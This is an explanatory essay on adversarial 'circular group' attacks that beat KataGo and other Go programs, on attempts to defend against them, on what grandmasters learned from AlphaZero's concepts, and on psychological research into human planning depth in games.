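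Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a beginner should win practically no games against either program. The adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies. KataGo's creator, David Wu, had separately tried test positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged circular groups. The weakness therefore seems to be common, and the win rates were probably low because the adversary's way of luring opponents was closely fitted to KataGo.

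### A human expert's game

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then carried out the attack without a computer's help. The method has four parts:

1. Build a small "inside" group and let the program surround it, so that the surrounding stones form a ring.
2. Surround the ring.
3. Make its capture certain before the program defends it.
4. Meanwhile, secure enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

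Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move, and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the same Go server. Pelrine captured the ring in the remaining game too, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win, according to *Human games*, the project's page of game records. Pelrine also beat this bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

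The game against KataGo at 100,000 visits shows how slowly the attack develops. Go records number every stone, so each numbered move is a half-move. By move 36, Pelrine, playing White, had set up the inside group near the top right. By move 95, KataGo's ring around that group had one gap left. Filling the gap was KataGo's best move, and it did so. By move 122, White had surrounded the ring. KataGo resigned at move 210, when none of its stones in that area could escape capture. That was 174 half-moves after the inside group was in place and 88 after White had surrounded the ring.

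In games against the adversary, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. In one of Pelrine's games against the server bot, the ring could no longer be saved at move 189, but the bot played on until move 237.

### Why search does not save the ring

If the network rates the ring as safe, a line in which KataGo leaves the ring undefended and takes points elsewhere scores well until the search reaches the capture. Defensive moves seem to waste a turn. The opponent's attacking moves do too, so the search rarely explores them. The network's estimate becomes reliable only when the stones are about to be captured.

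KataGo can miss a capture that is only a few moves away. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a game in which a later adversary beat KataGo at 65,536 visits. KataGo could still have saved its ring at move 210 by connecting it to other stones, but the adversary captured it at move 217. A search of that size can easily follow some lines for seven half-moves, but it has to choose the right ones. Suppose that, at each of the adversary's four turns, the search gives the attacking move one in 100 of the visits that reach the position. Even if it always chose the relevant reply for KataGo in between, only one visit in 100 million would reach the capture. Real searches adjust as they go, but they rely on the same faulty estimates to do so. The error resembles the horizon effect, but it isn't caused by a depth limit.

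More search does help. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits per move, found the last position in each where it could still have won, and had it search those positions again. KataGo chose a winning move in two of them at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000 and eight at 500,000. Because the positions were fixed, KataGo can't have improved just by building fewer rings when it searches more.

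An older adversary, trained against KataGo at no more than 256 visits, had produced those positions. The final version trained against up to 131,072 visits and learned to set its traps earlier. KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture came an average of 6.4 half-moves beforehand in the older adversary's wins, and 8.4 in the final adversary's wins against ten million visits. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost at a million, it still chose a losing move in all five.

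### Counting around the ring

Wu, posting as polytope in the LessWrong discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, proposed an explanation for the network's mistake. KataGo's network at the time, like Leela Zero's, used small filters that pass information between neighbouring points. A natural way to count a group's liberties is for each stone to take the count arriving from one side, add its own liberties and pass the total on. This works if the group has ends where the totals stop, but in a ring they keep circulating.

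In a ring of 20 stones with three liberties, a liberty count travelling around the ring reaches three after 20 steps, six after 40 and nine after 60. If a neighbouring enemy group has five liberties, the ring is losing the race to capture, but the network would rate the ring as winning. Wu's version of this explanation, in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, also covers eyes. If the network counted a ring's only eye twice, the ring would look permanently safe.

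A correct method is harder to learn because it would have to track which stones it had already counted. The network rarely needed such a method in training, since Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one in 1,000 games. Even in those games, the ring often survives for other reasons. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are very common and cause no trouble.

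There is good evidence that the ring itself matters. Wu compared positions in which a ring surrounded the inside group with others in which the surrounding stones did not form a closed loop. KataGo consistently misjudged only the positions with rings. Wang and colleagues made even smaller changes, such as swapping the colour of one stone, which broke the ring but left the best move, the liberties and the safety of every group the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered boards very differently.

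Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations on such pairs. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board. A similar small change had no such effect on these channels when the ring was already broken. The same channels had changed in a later version of KataGo that was trained on circular positions. But the researchers did not overwrite these channels to see whether the evaluation changed, and they note that the error may begin in earlier layers.

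None of this shows that the network counts anything twice. When another player challenged the explanation in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu replied, "Definitely it's not proven!" He had said he was over 70 percent confident in the general idea. Besides the edited boards, he had looked at KataGo's predictions of who would own each point, and at how far information about an eye spread along a group in shallow networks. A more direct test, which none of these studies tried, would be to train a probe to read liberty counts from ordinary groups and then apply it to a ring. If the hypothesis is right, the probe might output six or nine for a ring with three liberties.

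### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers began training it against the attack in December 2022. Wu picked positions by hand in which the attack was under way, and the developers started 0.08 percent of KataGo's practice games from them, later raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary could no longer beat KataGo when KataGo searched. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 percent of its games against that version of KataGo at 4,096 visits.

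Wu had noticed early on that KataGo improved mostly in positions close to the final capture. He expected the improvement to spread to earlier positions with each new network, because each network learns partly from searches that use the previous one. Until it spreads far enough, an attacker can succeed by making the capture inevitable before the game reaches the positions where KataGo has improved.

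*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. In the second, the researchers trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The third was a new Go program built on a transformer instead of small filters. It won two of three games against professionals. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

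| Defence | Attack | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Circular | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Circular | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Circular, adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Circular, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
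| Nine rounds | Circular, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Circular | 65,536 | 78% |

Training did make the attacks harder. FAR AI's post *Beyond the Board* reports that the circular attack on the December 2023 network won only 27 percent of games at 65,536 visits, and that the separately trained adversary in the table had almost no success at 4,096. But KataGo mainly learned to handle the kinds of ring it had already played against. In the nine-round experiment, each version beat all the earlier adversaries and then usually lost to the next one, which had changed the ring's size or position or the shape of the group inside it. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against.

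In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer lists some of what can vary, including the size of the ring, the size of its eye, the state of the group inside and whether the ring is racing an outside group. A network with a general method for judging rings would not have to learn the enormous number of combinations separately. These results, like KataGo's mistakes with liberties, therefore suggest that its network relies on many overlapping patterns.

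The transformer has no small filters but makes the same mistake, so small filters, which are part of Wu's explanation, can't be the whole cause. Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. Rings are rare in practice games, and that could still explain both networks' failures. Tseng and colleagues suspect training by self-play for a similar reason, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its errors. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

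Unlike the circular attacks, the "gift" attack needs no ring. KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The network's input marks moves forbidden by this rule, so it has the necessary information. Searching more protects KataGo from this attack better than from the circular ones.

Human experts can also carry out several of the attacks on the defended programs. Wu said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024) that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

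### Mistakes that amateurs can check

The circular attack takes most of a game to set up. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked instead for single positions that Go programs misjudge. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two "meaningless" stones, usually inside an area that one player had already secured. They counted a stone as meaningless if it changed the chance of winning by no more than ten percentage points, according to KataGo with 800 visits.

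In one example, Black can capture a large white group by playing at E1, and KataGo with 50 visits finds this move. When the researchers add two irrelevant stones far away, KataGo instead plays at E11 to save four of its own stones and lets the white group live. The researchers searched for such mistakes in altered positions from 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games. They found at least one serious mistake in every game when KataGo used its network alone or 25 visits, and in 68 percent of games when it used 50 visits. Such positions are still rare, given that each game offered about 600,000 altered boards to search.

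Lan and colleagues showed 100 of their examples to three amateur players, who quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 percent of cases. The players also saw the move that the program had chosen before the stones were added. With that move for comparison, they recognised every mistake made by a network alone, but only 70 percent of the subtler mistakes made with search. Checking a proposed answer is much easier than finding it, so this doesn't show that the players could have beaten the program from these positions.

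Lan and colleagues could not steer a real game into these positions. Wang and colleagues object that the altered boards are also unrealistic, since the move history given to the network implies that KataGo had just played one of the pointless stones. Lan and colleagues did find that many of the mistakes came from the network relying too heavily on the last move. When they averaged its choices over two orderings of the recent moves, the share of games in which one added stone could mislead the network fell from 84 to 58 percent. The network seems to have learned to answer near the opponent's latest stone, which works well in normal games.

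### Winning without knowing the program's plans

The adversary could consult KataGo's network for likely replies, but Pelrine had only learned from game records that KataGo overrates rings. This was enough to plan most of a game, because KataGo could play almost anything elsewhere as long as it left the ring undefended. Pelrine did not need to know which lines KataGo was searching or how it predicted the game would continue.

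The losses also don't show that KataGo fails to plan. It planned as any tree search does but misjudged the continuations. A program that only recognised patterns would lose in the same way, and KataGo's network without search lost every game, so we can't tell from the defeats whether a program plans badly or doesn't plan at all. The effect of search is more informative. With the same network and ten million visits per move, KataGo won 28 percent of games against an opponent that otherwise always beat it.

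## Whether people can learn the structure in machine play

Pelrine could beat KataGo by knowing one weakness. Learning what makes such a program strong is harder, and people can succeed in different ways. They may follow a program's line once they have seen it, state a rule that predicts its moves, or find similar moves themselves in new positions. Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. An amateur who has seen the g6 combination played out will understand it at once but may still miss the next knight sacrifice. An expert may find that sacrifice without being able to say what in the position suggested it.

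How much people can learn from a program's play is also evidence about where its long sequences of moves come from. If a few general ideas account for the sequences, a good player should be able to learn those ideas from examples. If the sequences come from searching millions of positions, or from a huge number of small learned adjustments, there may be no explanation short enough to teach.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

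McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, began with concepts that people already have. AlphaZero trained without human games, so there was no obvious reason to expect it to learn the same concepts. The researchers trained simple probes on its network, without the search, to predict parts of Stockfish's old handwritten evaluation, such as king safety and mobility. They added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Many of these became much easier to decode after about 32,000 of the million training steps, usually within the first ten of the network's 20 layers.

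The probe results also hint at look-ahead. In 12 positions, a probe trained to predict Stockfish's overall score rated White far too highly, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen during an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because its search follows exchanges to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network apparently has to account for the coming capture.

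Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's authors, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before he saw the other results. He judged that the program learned the value of the pieces between 16,000 and 32,000 training steps, and then improved mainly in king safety. His account roughly matches what the researchers found in the network. An expert could therefore describe the program's progress, at least while it was learning things that people already knew.

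However, McGrath and colleagues measured correlations, and they could not explain most of what they found in the later layers. Some of the network's preferences also seem to be accidents of training, and a student who copied these would learn more about one training run than about chess. In one opening where experts consider two replies about equally good, two training runs gave one reply a probability of around 90 percent and two others gave it less than 8 percent.

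### Chosen and rejected lines

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people do not have. They published a revised version as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They compared the lines that AlphaZero's search chose with the lines it rejected, because an ordinary probe needs labelled examples, which nobody can provide for an unknown concept.

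The researchers started with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of its network, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. These positions probably involve something that AlphaZero learned late. In each position, they ran the search and took its preferred line, five or ten half-moves long, along with clearly worse lines from the same search tree.

The network turns every position in these lines into a list of activations, 16,384 numbers in the layers that the researchers used for new concepts. They represented a concept as a list of weights of the same length, *v*, with as many zeros as possible, that satisfies

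v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step *t*. Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations *t* half-moves into the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the list at the same point in a rejected line. The product of weights and activations measures how strongly the concept is present, so the chosen line must score at least as high as the rejected one throughout. For something that a good line avoids, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers also included rejected lines that branched off later.

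With so many weights to adjust, this method can usually separate a small number of positions, whether or not the result means anything. Schut and colleagues also assume that a concept motivated the chosen line, although the search only compares values, priors and visits. As a check, they applied the method to strategic themes that people had already labelled. Pushing the network's activations in the direction of a theme helped it solve puzzles on that theme. The network therefore uses some of these directions, but the test does not show whether it uses the new ones.

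### Teaching a weaker network first

To discard meaningless concepts, the researchers tested whether each one could improve an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They collected other positions, called prototypes, that satisfied the concept's inequalities. The student was the latest saved version that agreed with the final network's first choice in fewer than 20 percent of these prototypes. They trained it to match the final network's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts.

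The next stage was meant to eliminate concepts already present in human play. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network, and found the main directions in which the activations varied in each set. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than those from human games. This removed another 27.1 percent, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

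A concept can pass this test without being new to people, because the comparison shows how AlphaZero's network responds to positions from human games, and those positions do not reveal everything the players understood or considered.

### Four grandmasters

Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave studied the remaining concepts. Each player worked on a different set of three or four. They tried to solve four puzzles per concept, saw AlphaZero's best lines for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned each puzzle to the first or second test and never told the players what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

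| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster made the natural developing move, White's bishop to e3. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, provokes Black into attacking it by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. The pawn move weakens the black king. In one of the lines AlphaZero searched, this lets White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later, a trade that would leave White lost if the pawn were not on h6.

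After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" because the pawn on h6 hampers Black's plans and gives White's pawns a target. The explanation is good but does not mention the queen sacrifice, which Schut and colleagues consider the potentially novel part. People can evidently follow a line and justify its first move without giving the reason researchers find in the search.

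The same player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept in the first test and two of four in the second. Another puzzle starts with a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn advance in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues concede that it may be unclear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. They describe the concept loosely as improving one's own pieces, restricting the opponent's and exploiting weaknesses. That description would fit many good moves, and a reader could rarely use it to predict AlphaZero's. The study therefore measured whether players could find similar moves, but not whether anyone could state the rule behind them.

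### A missing comparison

Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, the standard error is at least 0.3, so the average gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of seven.

A bigger problem is the lack of a control group of grandmasters who studied solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the second test. The grandmasters may have done better in that test because they had become used to the puzzles, or because AlphaZero's solutions had taught them to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, but argue that top players look for unobvious ideas anyway. They did include a control for the student network, by training it on random positions.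 Random assignment prevented any systematic difference in difficulty, but with only four puzzles per concept, one set could easily have been harder by chance.

The scores may also understate what the players learned. In the second test, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. But in the first test, one player found AlphaZero's pawn move and missed the queen manoeuvre meant to follow it.

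The results make it plausible that the players learned something from AlphaZero's examples, perhaps only a feel for its style, but they are weak evidence that anyone learned a particular concept. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

Some of AlphaZero's moves also depend on calculation that no concept can replace. In one puzzle, it moved its queen to the corner, a1, although Black was threatening to attack on the other side of the board. The move works because of a tactical defence that the grandmaster called hard to spot. A player who learned to make such queen moves without calculating the defence would lose games.

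### Perfect play from a table

Endgame databases are especially hard to learn from because they contain perfect play without any explanation. A program builds one by working backwards from checkmate. It lists every position with a given set of pieces and marks the checkmates. It then marks the positions where the winning side can give checkmate at once, then those where the losing side cannot avoid reaching one of them, and so on. When it finishes, every position has a result and a number of moves needed to reach it. To choose a move, the program looks up the positions that its legal moves lead to and picks the move that leads to the best one.

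In 1978, the grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win with a king and queen against BELLE, a chess program that had a king and rook and used such a database. With perfect play, the queen wins from almost any position, capturing the rook or giving mate within 31 moves. (Here, one move means a turn by each side.) Browne had 50 moves, because a game is drawn if 50 pass without a capture or a pawn move. In the first game, he conceded a draw after 45 moves, according to DavidMMIX's *Browne v Belle*. *MARK RUBERY CHESS* reports that Browne prepared better for a rematch and won the rook on move 50, which was at least 19 moves more than a perfect player would have needed.

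People can find some structure in this endgame. In the last 16 moves of the rematch, Browne repeatedly used zugzwang, in which the opponent would be safe if he could pass, but every legal move worsens his position. Players also call one of the rook's best set-ups the "third-rank defence". Such ideas helped Browne, a grandmaster, win, but they did not let him reproduce the table's moves.

Two bishops against a knight proved even more difficult. Endgame theory had held that the knight could usually draw, until Ken Thompson's 1983 database showed that the bishops generally win if the 50-move limit is ignored. Learning how to win is harder than learning that result. The endgame specialist John Roycroft studied the problem while working with the AI researcher Donald Michie's group from April 1984 to October 1985. From the start he had the correct result for every position, but he still had to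 look for a method of winning.

A plan that a person can state covers many positions in a few words, such as "drive the king to the edge, then separate it from the rook". The way a table is built does not ensure that its best moves will fit such a description. The program calculates each number from those of neighbouring positions, and the quickest win can depend on the exact square of every piece, so moving one king by a square may change the best move completely. Two kings, a queen and a rook can stand on the board in about 15 million ways (64 × 63 × 62 × 61, including illegal positions). If two moves win equally fast, the table ranks them equally, even if only one continues the same idea.

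Under Bush and colleagues' definition, a program that reads its moves from a finished table does not plan during the game, because all the work of tracing consequences was done when the table was built. An observer could still easily credit BELLE, playing from such a table, with a 50-move defensive plan.

### Knowing everything KataGo knows

Daniel Filan, who later interviewed Jenner about the chess experiments, challenged readers to know everything that KataGo, then the best Go program, had learned about Go. Anyone who succeeded should be able to predict, without running KataGo, how it would respond to an unfamiliar strategy, such as an opponent who copies its moves. They should also be able to write a program that plays the same way without copying KataGo's weights.

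One commenter thought it was probably impossible for people to learn the structure in machine play, because much of KataGo's knowledge might be a weighted sum of 20,000 features, and there is no reason why the weights should follow a simpler rule. The commenter compared this knowledge to an endgame table, which a person can hardly understand except by understanding how to build it. Another commenter proposed the more modest goal of compressing the program's knowledge into a one-year course for professional players.

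One participant in the discussion suggested that Go programs might be easier to learn from than chess programs, whose advantage over people comes more from tactics. A chess program may win because a pawn move ten moves into a line prevents a knight move three moves later. A Go program's advantage comes more from judging positions, and a person can learn that a certain shape is better than everyone thought. But the participant was not very confident, because the shape's value might depend on details that look arbitrary even to strong players.

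Someone else objected that a move in Go can have important consequences 100 moves later, and that AlphaGo seemed to rely less on local patterns than human professionals do. The first participant answered that neither people nor programs usually calculate tactics 100 moves ahead, so an advantage that appears that late must be strategic, and that strategy is easier to learn than tactics.

Even if that is right, a judgement that a program makes without search may be impossible to teach. KataGo's trouble with rings suggests that its network relies on many overlapping rules of thumb. If it does, a student who learned the rules without their exceptions would often misapply them.

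How much people can learn from a program's moves also depends on its training goal. AlphaGo was trained only to win, so when it was far ahead it sometimes made moves that looked random. KataGo, which also gives a small weight to the final score, makes such moves less often. AlphaZero's training did not reward quick wins, and Schut and colleagues suggest that this may have produced concepts that people find hard to learn. In one drawn position, AlphaZero forced the draw at once. A grandmaster called this the worst practical choice, because other moves carried no risk and gave a human opponent chances to make a mistake.

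### Rules that people can read

Another approach is to generate strategies in a readable form from the start. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026) represents chess strategies as logical rules that recommend a move when a position has certain features. A rule for forks can require that the moved piece attack two opposing pieces. The paper's program searched for rules that fitted as many as possible of 1,297 moves by online beginners and as few as possible of the moves they did not make.

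The researchers tested the rules on 100 other positions from beginners' games. They measured how often the rules applied and used a chess engine to measure how far the recommended moves were from the beginners' own. When that engine was Stockfish, the rules imitated the beginners better than random play did. Random play is a weak baseline, and the rules describe weak human players instead of a superhuman program. A readable rule can also recommend bad moves. For example, a fork rule with no further conditions would recommend forks in which the opponent can take the attacking piece.

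In a simpler setting, Krishnan and colleagues trained a transformer to write short programs in Karel, a teaching language for moving an agent around a grid and having it pick up or put down markers. Anyone who reads a line such as "while the way ahead is clear, move" can predict what the agent will do in a grid they have never seen. The transformer's programs scored higher than those of an earlier method, LEAPS, on four of six tasks, the same on one and lower on another. The transformer tried at most 63 programs per task, while LEAPS tried between 295 and about 30,000.

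Krishnan and colleagues want strategies that players can understand and that measurably improve their play. They have not yet tested the chess rules or the Karel programs on people.

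## How human and machine planning compare

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether strong chess players look further ahead than weaker ones or recognise more patterns, much as p.b. and Jenner disagreed about Leela. Their evidence comes mostly from what players say, remember and choose, because they cannot overwrite part of a player's thinking to see whether the chosen move changes.

### Chunks, templates and suggested moves

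The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. According to *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić, 2025), he found no difference in search depth between stronger and weaker players, probably because he used a single, fairly simple position. In studies with other positions, better players looked further ahead, and one grandmaster looked as far as 40 half-moves ahead.

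Memory separated the players much more clearly. After seeing a position for five seconds, masters could rebuild almost all of it, while novices could place only three or four pieces. When the pieces stood on random squares, the masters failed too, as Matuschak notes in *Chase and Simon*. But later research found that experts also remember random chess material better, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*. A few familiar groups of pieces will appear on a random board by chance, though, so the masters may still have been relying on patterns.

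In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tried to find the units in which players remember a position. Three players, ranging from a novice to a master, copied one position while it stayed in view and rebuilt another from memory. Chase and Simon used the players' separate glances at the board, and their long pauses while remembering, to divide the pieces into groups, which they called chunks. A chunk usually contains three or four pieces, which the player remembers as one unit. Someone who can keep about seven items in mind would therefore remember more than 20 pieces in chunks, instead of seven separate pieces.

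The usual estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 chunks. Players remember mirror images of normal positions less well than normal positions, so a chunk probably includes the squares its pieces stand on. Such chunks are near the narrow end of Jenner's scale of generality. A master might store the g6 combination separately from its mirror image on the other side of the board.

Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon later added templates, larger structures with a fixed core and slots for details that vary. A template for the g6 puzzle might fix the king in the corner and leave a slot for the piece that guards g8.

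In this theory, memory links each chunk or template to typical moves, so recognising the pattern brings a move to mind. Campitelli and colleagues explain that players can look ahead by repeating this step. Players imagine making the move, recognise patterns in the new position, and get the next move from those. AlphaZero's search is similar, because its network suggests moves at every position in the tree. A player who found the knight sacrifice this way would be both recognising patterns and looking ahead, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

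### Inferring depth from choices

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a game simpler than chess in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, because researchers have struggled to build models that predict individual chess players' moves. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game still has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions.

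Their model of a human player scores a position by counting features, such as three pieces in a line with room for a fourth, and multiplying each count by a weight. It subtracts the opponent's total and also takes account of whose pieces are nearer the centre. It then runs a best-first search:

1. Follow the principal variation found so far to its last position.
2. Add the position after each legal move, and discard any that score far below the best one.
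3. Carry the new scores back by minimax, which may change the principal variation.
4. Stop with a small fixed probability, or go back to the first step.

The model also overlooks some features at random, as an inattentive player would.

Nobody can observe this search in a person, so the researchers look for the model settings that make a player's actual moves most probable. They then run the model with those settings and measure the length of its principal variation. For example, if a player often prepares wins that a short search would miss, the fitted model will tend to search further ahead.

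With settings fitted to each player, the model predicted 40.8 percent of the moves left out of the fitting. In another experiment, 30 people played over five sessions. Between the first and last sessions, their estimated planning depth rose by about one half-move, and they overlooked fewer features. Their ratings rose by about 90 points, of which the researchers attribute 36 to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Planning depth also increased with experience among 1,000 people who played a version of the game on their phones.

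When players had 20 seconds per move instead of five, their estimated planning depth increased but their play did not improve. In the model, this is because they also overlooked more features.

The estimates, usually four to six half-moves, are higher than players' own reports and the results of some earlier studies. Van Opheusden and colleagues warn against assuming that players plan all of those moves equally firmly. Random errors in the model's scores add up along each line, so the model plans later moves only loosely. It also often keeps searching after its choice has settled. A version that stops sooner gives lower depths, but they still increase with experience.

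Pattern recognition may explain part of the increase. In a memory test, experienced players were better than beginners at rebuilding the features that the model counts. If they also recognise these features faster during a game, they can evaluate more positions in the same time and search further. *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the study, presents the study as a contribution to the old debate over pattern recognition and look-ahead, but if this explanation is right, the two improve together.

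### What the search model misses

In *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023) used neural networks to look for mistakes in this model. They trained the networks to predict people's moves, using data from 10.9 million games on the phone version. The largest network predicted 41.7 percent of moves in games kept out of training. The search model, this time with the same settings for all players, predicted 34.9 percent.

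A direct comparison between the model and the players would have been hard to interpret. Most positions after the opening occur only once in the data, so a move the model fails to predict may just be a blunder. The network learns from many similar positions, so if it predicts a move to which the model gives a low probability, the model is probably missing a systematic pattern in how people play.

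The researchers inspected the largest disagreements and changed the model to fit what they found. People often open in a corner, especially the upper left, for no strategic reason. They also block immediate threats that the model missed. The model had scored attacking moves so highly that it discarded the blocking move before searching it. Correcting both problems closed only about a tenth of the gap between the model and the network, measured by the log probability they gave to people's moves. A third change, which gave value to lines without room for four pieces, brought no further improvement.

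The network predicts people's moves better than a model that searches future positions, even though the network generates none. A search model's success at predicting moves is therefore weak evidence that people search. Van Opheusden and colleagues have better evidence from response times and eye movements. People took longer over positions where the search model searched for longer, and they tended to look at the squares its search visited. The correlations were moderate, at about 0.35 for response times and 0.54 for eye movements, but a model of choices alone would not predict either.

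### Playing a game for the first time

People seem to search much less in a game they have never played. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, made 121 games by varying the board, the length of the winning line and other rules. Their "Intuitive Gamer" model looks one step ahead, giving each legal move the score

2^a + 2^b + 2^(1 − d)

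Here *a* is the length of the longest line the move would make that could still win, *b* is the length of the line the opponent would make by moving there instead, minus a half, and *d* is the distance from the centre on a scale from 0 to 1. In a game of four in a row, making a line of three adds 8 to the score, and preventing one adds about 5.7. Special rules for decisive moves raise these amounts to 32 for completing four and 16 for blocking four. The model then chooses a move at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely. It accounts for the opponent only through *b* and does not calculate how the opponent would reply.

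The researchers compared the Intuitive Gamer with an "Expert Gamer" based on the model of van Opheusden and colleagues. The Expert Gamer runs 636 search iterations per move, the average in the earlier data, and looks about five half-moves ahead. It evaluates about 500 times as many boards as the Intuitive Gamer. When 302 people played a selection of the games, once each, the Intuitive Gamer gave their moves about 1.7 times as much probability on average as the Expert Gamer did. Late in a game, when fewer moves were available, deeper models did about as well as the Intuitive Gamer.

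Another 238 people judged how fair the games were without playing them. The simpler model matched their judgements best when it played about six imagined games against itself and averaged the results. It explained 81 percent of the variation in them, compared with 65 percent for the Expert Gamer. Each imagined game could run to the end, but the model looked only one step ahead when choosing each move. A policy network can play out a long Go ladder in much the same way, without planning the whole sequence.

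The Expert Gamer is an imperfect comparison, because Collins and colleagues had not checked that it describes experts in these games. Its poor fit could come partly from how it scores positions. However, the Intuitive Gamer also matched the fairness judgements less well when the researchers made it search deeper.

Beginners may start by looking one step ahead and learn to search further, but practice probably does not explain the whole difference between one step and five. The search model of van Opheusden and colleagues estimated that phone players searched more than five half-moves deep in their first 20 games. Either people deepen their search very quickly, or the two models give different depths for similar thinking. Neither study fitted both models to the same players from their first game onwards.

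### Depth that depends on the problem

People can also adjust how far ahead they plan to suit a problem. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) asked people to collect every "gem" on a grid by drawing a path that visited no point twice. Always going to the nearest gem solved some problems but led to a dead end in others.

The researchers wrote eight versions of a planner. The simplest finds the shortest path to one gem, follows it and then plans again. The most far-sighted finds the shortest path through eight gems at a time. The researchers defined a problem's required depth as the smallest number of gems a planner must consider at a time to solve it. They then compared the planners with 65 people, using only the part of each attempt before the person first backtracked. In all eight groups of problems, the planner that looked only as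 far ahead as the required depth matched people's behaviour most often.

Part of this match follows from the definition, since a shallower planner can never solve the problem and so must differ from people who solved it. The finding that deeper planners also matched people less often is more informative. But when the researchers allowed for random errors, a planner with a fixed depth of eight gems described people about as well as one that adapted its depth.

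It is unclear how people would know the required depth in advance. They might judge it from the general look of the grid, or search a short way first and go further if that fails. The Sokoban networks of Bush and colleagues also needed more thinking steps for longer corridors, though they built their routes from both ends. AlphaZero's training games, by contrast, used 800 visits for every move, whether the choice was easy or hard.

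### Following up the last move

In *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems*, Amir, Tyomkin and Hart (2022) showed 915 people unfinished games, similar to four in a row, in which X could force a win within three to five moves. Before they answered, the participants could try out moves for both sides on a practice board, which made part of their search visible.

A standard alpha-beta search needed between 49 and 97,098 moves to solve these positions. People tried 21 to 40 on average, and hardly more on difficult positions than on easy ones. Their success rate fell by a factor of two or three as the number of moves the search needed grew by a factor of 2,000. These counts exclude any moves that people only imagined, and the paid online participants may have wanted to finish quickly.

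People narrowed the search partly by building on their own earlier moves. After placing an X, they usually looked next at squares on the lines that X could help complete. Amir and colleagues call this focus a "shutter". To test whether the position itself caused this focus, they gave some people a position that others had reached through their own trial moves. Those who had reached it themselves concentrated on far fewer squares than those who were given it.

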